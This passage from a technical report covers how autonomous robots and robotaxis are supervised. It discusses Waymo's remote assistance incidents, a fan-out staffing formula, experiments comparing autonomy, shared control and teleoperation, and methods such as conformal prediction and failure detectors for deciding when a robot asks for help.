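| The robot misreads the scene and carries on | May notice, if attentive | Cannot catch it, because the robot never asks |
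| The robot makes a mistake that causes harm within a second | Will usually be too late | Will be too late |
| The hazard does not show up in the sensor data | Cannot see it | Cannot see it |

A person on call therefore cannot catch an error that the robot has not detected. A car can request help when it cannot tell whether a shape is a cyclist, but if it classifies the cyclist as a road sign with high confidence, it will drive on, and the assistant will learn of the mistake only afterwards, if at all. On-call supervision is therefore only as good as the robot's ability to detect when it might be wrong.

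Waymo relies on this kind of supervision, so its remote assistants do not continuously monitor any car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, which was useful but could not have prevented the collision.

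Someone watching that car's video might not have prevented it either. At 17 mph, a car travels more than 11 m during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, and any network delay adds to that distance. Continuous supervision is more useful when an error develops slowly. A person watching a robot mow a park, for example, may have half a minute to notice that it is heading for a flower bed.

The main drawback of continuous supervision is how much of a person's time it takes. If a supervisor watches four robots in turn for five seconds each, any one robot is on screen for five seconds out of every twenty. If that robot makes an error that is visible for three seconds, the chance that any part of the error appears on screen is (5 + 3) / 20, or 40%. Showing all four pictures at once would put every error on the screen, but the supervisor could still look closely at only one at a time.

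### The school bus in Austin

Even when a robot doubts the right thing and asks a person about it, the person may give the wrong answer. NTSB investigators describe such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that they may revise.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students in daylight and clear weather. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

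An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the agent replied.

The car had stopped correctly and sent the right question, but the remote assistant's wrong answer led it to commit a traffic violation. The drivers of the other vehicles made the same mistake, though a remote assistant is there to do better than the average driver, and one who gives wrong answers can affect many cars.

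NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The agent may have misread the picture or answered too quickly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence and whether latency had made the picture out of date, but neither seems a likely cause. According to the same office, Waymo's agents without US licences work overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. Several vehicles also passed the bus while the car stood still, so a delay of a fraction of a second should not have mattered.

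The car could reject bad advice, but that did not help here because it had asked about something it could not judge by itself. A wrong "Yes" would only have delayed the car, so it makes sense to demand more certainty for a "No". A second agent could check any answer that would allow a car to pass a possible school bus. This would roughly double the staff time for those requests, and it would help less than expected if both agents saw the same unclear picture.

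Remote assistance explains only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company had already recalled more than 3,000 cars to update software that could let them pass a stopped school bus after first slowing or stopping. In November 2026, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, began examining whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. It is unclear in how many of these the car had asked for help.

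Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the authorities act on it.

### Neglect time and fan-out

How many robots can one person on call look after? The answer depends on how long each robot can work without help and how long the person needs to help it. *Autonomy*, part of an online guide to human–robot interaction, describes the first of these as a way to measure autonomy: a highly autonomous robot is one that a person can neglect for a long time. The number of robots that one person can handle is called the fan-out:

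fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works for 30 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. While it is working, a person can help 30 other robots for a minute each. One person can look after 31 robots, including the first.

If each robot works for only 3 minutes in a bad hour before needing 2 minutes of help, the fan-out falls to 3 / 2 + 1 = 2.5. A team that could easily manage its robots in a normal hour would then need about twelve times as many people.

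The formula gives a maximum, because it leaves the person no free time and assumes that robots take turns neatly. Real requests sometimes arrive together. The table shows what happens if the 30 minutes and the 1 minute are only averages, and the actual times vary randomly according to an exponential distribution, a common assumption in models of queues:

| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help begins |
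|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 23 s |
| 20 | 62% | 1 min 16 s |
| 31 | 89% | 4 min |

With 31 robots, each one waits an average of four minutes for one minute of help. That wait may be fine in a warehouse aisle but not in a traffic lane. Supervisors who share requests as a team can do better than supervisors working separately, because anyone who is free can take the next request. The interaction time should also include understanding the scene, which can take longer than giving the answer.

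A more serious difficulty is measuring neglect time. If a company measures it as the time between requests for help, a robot that confidently makes mistakes will appear highly autonomous because it rarely asks. A software update could double the apparent fan-out just by making robots ask less often. Neglect time should therefore end when the robot's performance becomes unacceptable, whether or not it has asked for help. To measure this, someone must review samples of the robot's unsupervised work.

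According to figures Waymo has published, in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each agent. This ratio is rough because not all of the cars would have been on the road at once. The 70 also included a team that handles emergencies and the aftermath of collisions, so fewer agents may have been available for ordinary questions.

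Waymo does not disclose how often its cars ask for help, so any estimate of the agents' workload needs an assumed rate. Its cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. As an illustration, suppose they asked once every five miles, roughly the rate that Cruise confirmed for its cars in 2023, and that each answer took 30 seconds. With 70 agents on duty, each would receive about 68 requests an hour and be busy 57% of the time. They could handle the requests in an average hour, but not twice as many requests. Waymo's actual rate may be much lower.

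### The San Francisco power cut

Requests surged on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions with hazard lights flashing and blocked traffic. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles, and he called Waymo's chief executive to have the cars removed. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed the next day.

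Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the power cut caused a sudden spike in these requests. The requests backed up, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

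The fan-out formula shows how this can happen. With the illustrative figures above, 1,000 cars would need about 32 agents in a normal hour and 400 in a bad one. Waymo has not said how many agents were on duty that day, but even the 70 it had two months later were meant to serve every city where it operated. The request rate could have been far lower than in this example and still caused a backlog.

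Averages from ordinary days are a poor guide to staffing because a power cut affects many cars at once. If 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of needing help in a given minute, and their problems are unrelated, about ten will need it. If the power fails across several districts, hundreds may need help within minutes. Waiting cars can then create more work by blocking others. Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocked this way by other robotaxis, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. He suspects that companies lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

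Waymo plans to have its cars request confirmation less often in such conditions. The company wrote that it had introduced these requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. An update would give cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

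The update increases neglect time in the formula, which is probably the most effective way to prevent the same backlog. If the cars were already handling dark signals correctly, the confirmations added delay but little safety. But Waymo did not publish how often its agents had answered that a car should not proceed. That figure would show how many mistakes the confirmations had prevented, and therefore how risky it is to remove them.

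Critics wanted more than a software update. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised NHTSA, said regulators should make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted companies to prove that their cars could handle an earthquake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that both supported extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

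Koopman's objection is harder for Waymo to answer, because information about power cuts will not help a car that comes to a cracked road or a fallen building. Backup staff could help with unfamiliar scenes like these, but only if a company can bring in hundreds of trained people within minutes and the cars can still contact them. Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and that some experts suspected the cars had stopped because they lost contact. Waymo mentions only the backlog. If contact was lost as well, extra staff could not have helped the cars that were cut off.

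## How to compare autonomy, shared control and teleoperation for a given job

Each control mode has its own typical failures. Remote drivers react late, supervisors overlook rare errors, and software misreads scenes. Choosing a mode for a job requires estimating how often each would fail there and how much harm those failures would do.

### Adding up the expected harm

For each mode m, the total to compare is:

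total(m) = Σ P(s) · F(m, s) · H(m, s) + K(m) + R(m)

The sum covers every situation s that the robot may meet. P(s) is the probability of the situation, F(m, s) is the probability that mode m fails in it, and H(m, s) is the harm if it does. K(m) is the operating cost, including the operator's pay, and R(m) is the risk to anyone who has to be on site for the mode to work. H, K and R need to be in the same unit, such as money, and the best mode has the lowest total.

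*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. The rule depends on how often each would miss faults and raise false alarms, how likely a fault is, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones.

Simpler rules don't account for how much harm a failure would cause. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015) gives the person more control as the machine becomes more likely to fail. This is reasonable if all failures are about equally bad and the person would do better. But if a robot stacking cushions and a robot cutting near an artery were equally likely to fail, the rule would give the person the same amount of control over both.

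Operating cost is also easy to underestimate, because people spend time rescuing robots as well as controlling them. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) describes a system that predicts how well teleoperation and several autonomous controllers would perform, then chooses among them to minimise the burden on the operator. The system needs the operator less often as one of its controllers learns.

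### When the mode with more successes is worse

Suppose the robot in the earlier example drills one hole in each wall panel, and one panel in ten hides a cable. A misplaced hole costs £20 to repair, and a damaged cable costs £5,000. With shared control, the operator has the wiring plans and can usually avoid cables, but places other holes less accurately than the software does. The figures are invented, and for panels with a cable they count only damage to the cable.

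| | Autonomy | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Panels without a cable (90%) | 5% fail: £0.90 | 20% fail: £3.60 |
| Panels with a cable (10%) | 5% fail: £25.00 | 1% fail: £5.00 |
| Operator's time per hole | – | £1.00 |
| Expected cost per hole | £25.90 | £9.60 |

Autonomy succeeds on 95% of the panels and shared control on only 82%, but autonomy costs more than twice as much. If a cable detector prevented all the cable damage, autonomy would cost £0.90 per hole and shared control £4.60, so autonomy would be the better choice.

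The harm of a failure depends partly on how easily someone can undo it. A builder can fill a misplaced hole and drill again, but a cut cable may leave a building without power. Recovery can also be dangerous. If a technician has to climb a scaffold to free a jammed drill, the risk of that climb is part of the harm.

Success rates may also leave out harm to bystanders. A robot could drill a perfect hole in a façade while dropping debris on the pavement below. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, rates the risk of each task by how severe an injury could be, how often people, including bystanders, are exposed, and whether they could avoid the hazard. It also advises assessing identical robots separately, since one may stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway.

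Serious harm is hard to measure because it is usually rare. If a robot injures nobody in 100 trials, its true injury rate could still be as high as about 3% per trial. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One possible safeguard is to reject any mode whose risk of death exceeds a fixed limit, however good its average results are.

### Three tasks on a mock building wall

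Chen and colleagues tested all three modes in a Hong Kong laboratory, where their two-armed robot drilled, placed brackets and fastened screws on a concrete plate. The layout forced the robot to turn an arm over to reach its target, which is awkward by remote control.

The ten operators had never controlled a robot through a virtual-reality headset. They spent 20 minutes getting used to the headset and made three practice attempts at each task. Each operator then made ten recorded attempts at each task by teleoperation and ten with shared control, so there were 100 trials for each combination of task and control mode. The order of the two modes varied between operators.

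In shared control, the division of work depended on the task. For drilling, the operator chose the target and brought the drill close to it, the robot aligned the drill and made the hole, and the operator then withdrew the drill. The autonomous mode ran 100 times per task without an operator. It followed fixed rules and preset waypoints and could not replan if something changed.

The table gives the success rate and the average time of the successful attempts:

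| Task | Autonomy | Shared control | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 96%, 15 s | 82%, 39 s | 53%, 93 s |
| Placing a bracket | 97%, 41 s | 81%, 74 s | 4%, 199 s |
| Fastening a screw | 93%, 58 s | 68%, 110 s | 3%, 231 s |

Autonomy was the fastest and most successful mode in all three tasks. For drilling, operators rated their workload, on a scale of 0 to 100, at 33 with shared control and 62 with teleoperation.

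A drilling attempt counted as a success if it produced a measurable hole without a jam, a safety stop or a timeout, even if the hole was in the wrong place or too shallow. Successful teleoperated holes were on average 36 mm from the target and 31 mm deep, short of the intended 50 mm. Autonomous holes reached the full depth but were on average 15 mm off target. A builder might therefore reject many of the holes counted as successes.

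Small failure rates also add up over a whole job. Suppose a bracket needs four holes and four screws, each step gets one attempt, and failures are independent. Autonomy would finish 0.96⁴ × 0.97 × 0.93⁴, or about 62%, of the brackets without a failure, and shared control would finish about 8%. A real crew would try again after most failures, but even the autonomous robot would often need a way to recover.

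A separate drilling test suggests that operators do best when they make the decisions and leave the precise movements to the robot. When operators only chose the target, drilling succeeded in 92% of trials. It succeeded in 88% when they also brought the drill close to the wall. When they aligned the drill as well, success fell to 72%, and the average tilt of the holes rose from 3° to 12°.

### The same robot under disturbance

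Chen and colleagues then repeated the drilling task under eight kinds of disturbance. For each kind, they ran 100 new trials of autonomy and 100 of shared control. Under shared control, the operator could reinterpret the scene, correct the drill's position, retry a step or override the software.

| Condition | Autonomy | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96% | 82% |
| Falling objects | 93% | 82% |
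| 25% of the view blocked | 91% | 81% |
| Dim light | 75% | 80% |
| Changing coloured light | 63% | 76% |
| 50% of the view blocked | 56% | 77% |
| The robot's own arm in the way | 47% | 75% |
| Other moving objects | 42% | 74% |
| 75% of the view blocked | 33% | 73% |

Autonomy still led under the two mildest disturbances but fell far behind under the most severe ones, while shared control never lost more than 9 percentage points. The 5-point difference in dim light could be due to chance, but the 40-point difference with most of the view blocked is too large for that.

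The autonomous robot failed more often when a disturbance kept it from finding and reaching its target, even if the disturbance was predictable. Falling objects are hard to predict, but they hardly affected the robot. Dim light and an object that always blocks the same part of the view can both be entirely predictable, yet they caused many more failures. These results therefore do not fit well with a simple rule that autonomy suits predictable environments. In dim light, a work lamp might be cheaper than an operator.

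### How common a disturbance has to be

A site manager also needs to know how often each disturbance will occur. If 75% of the view is blocked in a share p of the jobs and conditions are otherwise normal, the success rates in per cent are:

- autonomy: 96(1 − p) + 33p = 96 − 63p
- shared control: 82(1 − p) + 73p = 82 − 9p

The two succeed equally often when 14 = 54p, so shared control succeeds more often if blockages affect more than about 26% of jobs. That figure is uncertain because each condition had only 100 trials. Autonomy's 14-point lead in normal conditions could easily be 8 points larger or smaller, which would put the crossover anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

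For dim light, the equation becomes 96 − 21p = 82 − 2p, and the crossover is at about 74%. It is about 52% for coloured light, 40% when half the view is blocked, and 30% for other moving objects. With falling objects or a quarter of the view blocked, autonomy does better even if the disturbance affects every job. A manager who knows that conditions are disturbed in 40% of jobs therefore also needs to know the type of disturbance to choose between the modes.

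These crossovers treat all failures as equally harmful. But a blocked view might hide a pipe or someone's hand, so failures there could be much worse. If a failure with the view blocked does k times as much harm as one in normal conditions, the modes are equal when:

14(1 − p) = 40kp, or p = 14 / (14 + 40k)

With k = 10, shared control becomes the better choice once blockages affect about 3.4% of jobs, instead of 26%.

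The operator's pay has the opposite effect. At £30 an hour, 40 seconds of an operator's time costs about £0.33. If each failure costs £20, this raises the crossover from 26% to about 29%. The increase would be larger if the operator were also paid to wait between holes.

### Letting the robot switch modes

The robot does not have to use one mode for every job. It could work autonomously by default and switch to shared control when a detector signals that the view is blocked. Suppose blockages affect 10% of jobs, and the detector catches 80% of them but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the jobs with a clear view:

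| Case | Share of jobs | Mode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, no alarm | 81% | Autonomy | 96% |
| Clear view, false alarm | 9% | Shared control | 82% |
| Blocked view, detected | 8% | Shared control | 73% |
| Blocked view, missed | 2% | Autonomy | 33% |

Combining autonomy with shared control gives a success rate of about 91.6%, compared with 89.7% for autonomy alone and 81.1% for shared control alone. The operator is called in for only 17% of jobs, though more than half of those calls are false alarms. A perfect detector would raise the success rate to 93.7%.

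With this detector, switching does better than autonomy alone only if blockages affect more than about 4% of jobs. Switching raises a job's chance of success by 40 percentage points when the detector correctly identifies a blockage, but lowers it by 14 points after a false alarm. If blockages are rarer than 4%, false alarms cause more failures than switching prevents, although switching could still be worthwhile if failures with a blocked view are especially harmful.

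The calculation also assumes that operators do as well when the robot calls them in as they did in the experiment, where they took part from the start. An operator who has been waiting for an hour may do worse.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) report in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* that people navigated better when they could switch between driving the robot and letting it drive itself than when they had only one mode. In simulation, performance improved further when the software could also switch modes. But with a real robot, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control, so designers have to decide whose choice of mode takes priority.

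### Skilled operators

Chen and colleagues' teleoperation results come from beginners, so they are a poor guide to what a trained operator could do. The team also did not test teleoperation under disturbance. Even if a blocked view had not affected the beginners at all, their 53% success rate at drilling would have been below the 73% for shared control, though well above the 33% for autonomy.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested both beginners and experts. Their robot arm used a vision-language-action model, which had learned its movements from examples, instead of fixed rules. In shared control, the model worked alone until the person touched the controls. The team compared three ways of combining the commands, so the table gives a range where results differed:

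| Test | Operators | Autonomy | Teleoperation | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, seen by webcam | 13 people with varied experience | 8% | 35% | 64–77% |
| Simulation with altered tasks and layouts | 14 people with varied experience | 8% | 44% | 44–75% |
| Simulation with altered tasks and layouts | Expert | 15% | 99% | 93–97% |
| Real arm, operator in the same room | Expert | 27% | 100% | 93–98% |
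| Simulated kitchen | Expert | 91% | 47% | 95% |

The tasks differed between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of skill, but it does show that teleoperation is not always the weakest mode. When the layout or task had changed, experts succeeded almost every time by teleoperation, while the model usually failed. Shared control succeeded nearly as often as the experts and was much faster. In the altered simulation, successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds with shared control and 46 seconds with teleoperation.

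The kitchen test shows how much a time limit can affect the ranking. Teleoperation succeeded in 47% of the tasks under the standard 12-second limit, but in 87% when the operator had three times as long. A short limit makes sense for work on a conveyor belt, but it would unfairly rule out teleoperation for a job that can take all afternoon.

The way the system combines commands also matters. In the simulation with 14 people, giving the person and the model equal weight was no better than teleoperation, probably because one task required the person to push steadily against the model's movement. The most successful method there set the model's weight by how well the two commands agreed:

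model's weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the two commands. The model has almost full control if they point the same way, half if they are at right angles, and almost none if they are opposed. Zhou and colleagues warn that blending can still cause collisions. If the model steers left of an obstacle and the person steers right, the average of the two commands may lead straight into it.

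Practice improves teleoperation but does not remove every difficulty. *Adaptor* (2026) found that operators succeeded more often with practice in every mode it compared. But *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that direct control often fails because of slight misalignments that operators can hardly see. This may help explain why so few of Chen and colleagues' beginners managed to fasten a screw. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), practice made teleoperation much more efficient, and teleoperation sometimes matched shared control at close range. Shared control saved the most time when the robot had to cross several rooms or line up with distant objects.

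Some people prefer to keep control even when it makes the robot less efficient. An experienced user with quadriplegia who tested Zhou and colleagues' arm at home ranked teleoperation first, although shared control was 15.5% faster and equally successful on the real arm. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) found a similar preference for teleoperation over full autonomy, even though teleoperation was worse by every objective measure. With an assistive robot, losing control may itself harm the user, so the comparison should include that harm. With a robot that drills holes for an employer, the operator's preference should probably count for less.

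### Learned policies

Chen and colleagues' autonomous mode used conventional automation, and a robot that had learned from experience might cope better. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes robots that share a single policy, the software that turns what a robot senses into movements. People first trained the policy with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised on their own, while people marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. This practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 81% to 97%.

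The team tested the policy on two robots that had not contributed to the training, and six people did the same tasks by teleoperation:

| Task | Learned policy | Average of six operators | Best operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 99.2% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 98.3% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Charging a phone | 97.5% | 71.7% | 95% |
| Assembling a stool | 93.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
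| Packing a phone | 98.3% | 75.0% | 95% |

The policy did better than the average operator at every task, so autonomy's lead in normal conditions is not limited to robots that follow fixed rules. The gap between the policy and the best operator was smaller, but each person made only 20 attempts per task, and picking the best score afterwards favours the humans. Operators also varied widely, with success rates at packing a phone ranging from 25% to 95%, so a company's choice of operator could matter as much as its choice of control mode.

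The researchers did not deliberately disturb these tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested their model with such disturbances, and the results resemble those for the rule-based building robot. In one simulated task, the model did well when an object was near its usual position but succeeded in only 23% of trials when the object was at least 15 cm away. With shared control, the success rate stayed above 93%. Learning from a whole fleet's experience might reduce this weakness, but confirming it would require a test with similar changes.

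Much of the other research does not address the question. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2025) covered 38 papers on robots that combine a mobile base with an arm, and found that most of the research was designed for static, known environments. Experimenters also often ignored communication delays or did not measure them. In Chen and colleagues' laboratory, commands reached the robot from the headset in only 45 ms. Both teleoperation and shared control might do worse over a slower connection.

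A company can fill part of this gap by testing the modes with its own operators and the disturbances it expects on its site. The smaller the difference it needs to detect, the more trials it needs. About 20 trials per mode are enough to distinguish success rates of 33% and 73%, but distinguishing 75% from 80% requires about 1,100 per mode. Both figures assume the usual statistical standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

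## When the robot should ask for help or stop

A robot that works alone by default gets help in time only if something triggers the request. Designers can choose among several triggers, and each can miss certain problems:

| Trigger | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is leaving its operating domain | Compare rainfall, position, speed and so on with their limits | Hazards that no limit covers |
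| The input is unfamiliar | Measure how far the sensor data, or values inside the robot's software, lie from those in normal work | Dangerous scenes that look ordinary |
| Sensors or predictions disagree | Compare an object's position according to two sensors, or compare several actions that the software proposes for the same moment | Errors that all of them share |
| Progress is too slow | Compare the robot's speed towards its goal with the expected speed | Fast progress towards the wrong goal |
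| The stakes are high | Check the next action against a list, or measure the distance to a known hazard | Hazards that the robot doesn't recognise |

High stakes can justify asking for help even when nothing suggests that the robot is failing. The risk score that Ruan and colleagues built for their disaster robot divides the severity of each hazard sign by the square of its distance. A sign 1 m away therefore counts 16 times as much as the same sign 4 m away.

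To measure slow progress, Chiou and colleagues compared a robot's speed with the speed that a planner would choose on an ideal map, without obstacles or sensor noise. Their software then smooths the difference, so that a brief pause doesn't count as a failure:

E_t = 0.06·e_t + 0.94·E_{t−1}

Here e_t is the latest shortfall in speed and E_t is the running average. A stopped robot has a shortfall of 0.1 m/s, the largest the software allows for. If it stays stopped, the average passes 0.07 m/s, roughly the level that triggers a switch, after 20 updates. A pause of five updates raises the average only to 0.027 m/s. The team chose the trigger level based on when people in an earlier experiment decided to switch.

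A single learned policy can also produce actions that disagree with each other. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, had a policy generate eight actions for the same moment and calculated how much the arm movements varied. A wide spread suggests that the policy is uncertain, but a narrow spread doesn't rule out an error, because the policy can generate the same wrong movement eight times.

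### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Most of these triggers compare a number with a threshold that somebody has to choose. The robot asks for help constantly if the threshold is too strict and makes mistakes without asking if it is too loose. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold from past cases.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots whose next step is chosen by a language model. Their system is called KnowNo. In one of their examples, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The method works as follows:

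1. Engineers collect cases like those the robot will meet and record the correct action in each. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each case, the language model lists four possible actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
3. The engineers calculate a score for each case, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct action. A high score means that the model considered the correct action unlikely.
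4. They sort the N scores from lowest to highest. If they will accept an error rate of ε, the threshold q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the engineers accept an error rate of 20%. The model assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 to the correct actions. Each score is 1 minus the probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The threshold is the eighth-lowest score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.70. The robot therefore keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30.

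If the model scores the plastic bowl at 0.55 and the metal bowl at 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

The method guarantees that the correct action will be among the remaining options at least 80% of the time, provided the new case comes from the same source as the other nine. Under that condition, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those ranks, the score is no higher than 0.70, so the robot keeps the correct action.

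This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, the plans were still correct in 87% of cases, but the system needed help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

The 80% is an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might have drawn, so an unlucky sample of nine cases could set a bad threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter rule, which gives 99% confidence that the threshold from their sample meets the target. For a target of 85% correct plans, this means calibrating for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

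In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo with this target planned correctly in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not whether the robot can carry it out. It also asked for help in two-thirds of the trials, so one person could not have supervised many such robots.

The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. The remote agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin shows why this is risky.

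### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The most serious limitation is that the cases the robot meets must come from the same mix of situations as the calibration cases, and an unpredictable environment breaks this assumption. Suppose the correct action is among the remaining options in 85% of familiar cases but only 40% of unfamiliar ones. If a fifth of the cases are unfamiliar, the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%.

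The robot would not necessarily ask for help more often in the new cases. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong action, that action is the only option left, and the robot carries it out. Conformal prediction works well for ambiguity that engineers have already sampled, such as a vague instruction that could refer to either of two bowls, but it cannot by itself detect that the robot has entered an unfamiliar environment.

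Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all cases. A robot could make the wrong choice every time a child is nearby and still meet an 85% target if children are rarely present. Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for dangerous situations, if they have enough examples of them.

They can also recalibrate when a site changes. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so labelling would be practical for each new phase of a building project. Collecting the cases would probably take longer, and the robot would need closer supervision in the meantime.

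Later work has mostly tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to train the language model with conformal prediction in mind, which leaves fewer options and reduces how often the robot needs help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports that badly distributed probabilities make a robot ask too much. To fix this, the model first lists what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is, then judges the possible actions. Both changes make the method more practical, but it still needs representative calibration cases.

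### Detecting failure during the task

KnowNo checks a choice before the robot acts. A robot can choose the right bowl and then drop it, so engineers also build failure detectors, which monitor the robot while it works. The two basic measures of a detector are the share of failures it catches and the share of successful attempts in which it raises a false alarm.

How quickly a detector catches failures also matters, but reported detection times can mislead. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses a common definition of detection time that averages only over the failures the detector catches, so a detector that catches a few obvious failures and misses the rest could look very fast.

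Conformal prediction can also set the alarm threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrated detectors on 19 successful runs and accepted a false-alarm rate of 5%. By the usual rule, the runs' scores are ranked from lowest to highest and the threshold is the score at position 20 × 0.95 = 19. With 19 runs, that is the highest score. The next successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it.

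A single threshold may suit one stage of a task but not another, because some successful movements look unusual. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore uses a threshold that varies during the task. Both kinds of threshold still depend on calibration runs that resemble the robot's actual work. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered tasks makes it more reliable when conditions change.

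*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a detector that examines the values inside a learned policy. It breaks these values down into features, many of which a person can name, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "about to close the gripper". If the second is active without the first, the policy may be closing the gripper too early. MIND raises an alarm when the features' pattern over time differs enough from that of successful attempts.

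The results were much better in simulation than on a real robot:

| Test | Failures caught | False alarms in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% |
| Real robot placing a pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 13% (one attempt) |
| Real robot stacking cups | All failures on the second cup, none on the first | 13% |

With only eleven failures, the stove result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 39% to 94%. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that operators stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which gave the detector little time to observe each failure. In the stove test, the detector typically raised the alarm about two seconds before the operator stopped the arm.

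The simulated result also depends on how often the robot fails. Ahmed and colleagues moved and rotated objects so that 30% of attempts would fail. At that rate, 93% of the alarms would be real. If the robot failed in only 2% of attempts, about 60% of the same detector's alarms would be false, and people might stop taking them seriously.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate alarm helps only if the robot or a person can do something useful in response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by saving the states of simulated robots during a task, then restarting them from the same point with different responses. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 included a point from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery. In some other conditions, the script made recovery less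 likely.

They also calculated how many false alarms are tolerable when the response is to stop and start again. Leaving out some details of timing, the break-even rate is:

f = p / (1 − p) × d × S / F

Here p is the share of attempts that would fail, d is the share of failures that the detector catches, S is the benefit of stopping a failure early, and F is the loss from interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded.

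In their simulations, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would help only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts. A missed failure wasted only the rest of that attempt, while a false alarm meant a reset and a whole new attempt. None of the real detectors they tested in the main conditions did better than never intervening, although most scored well on the usual measures.

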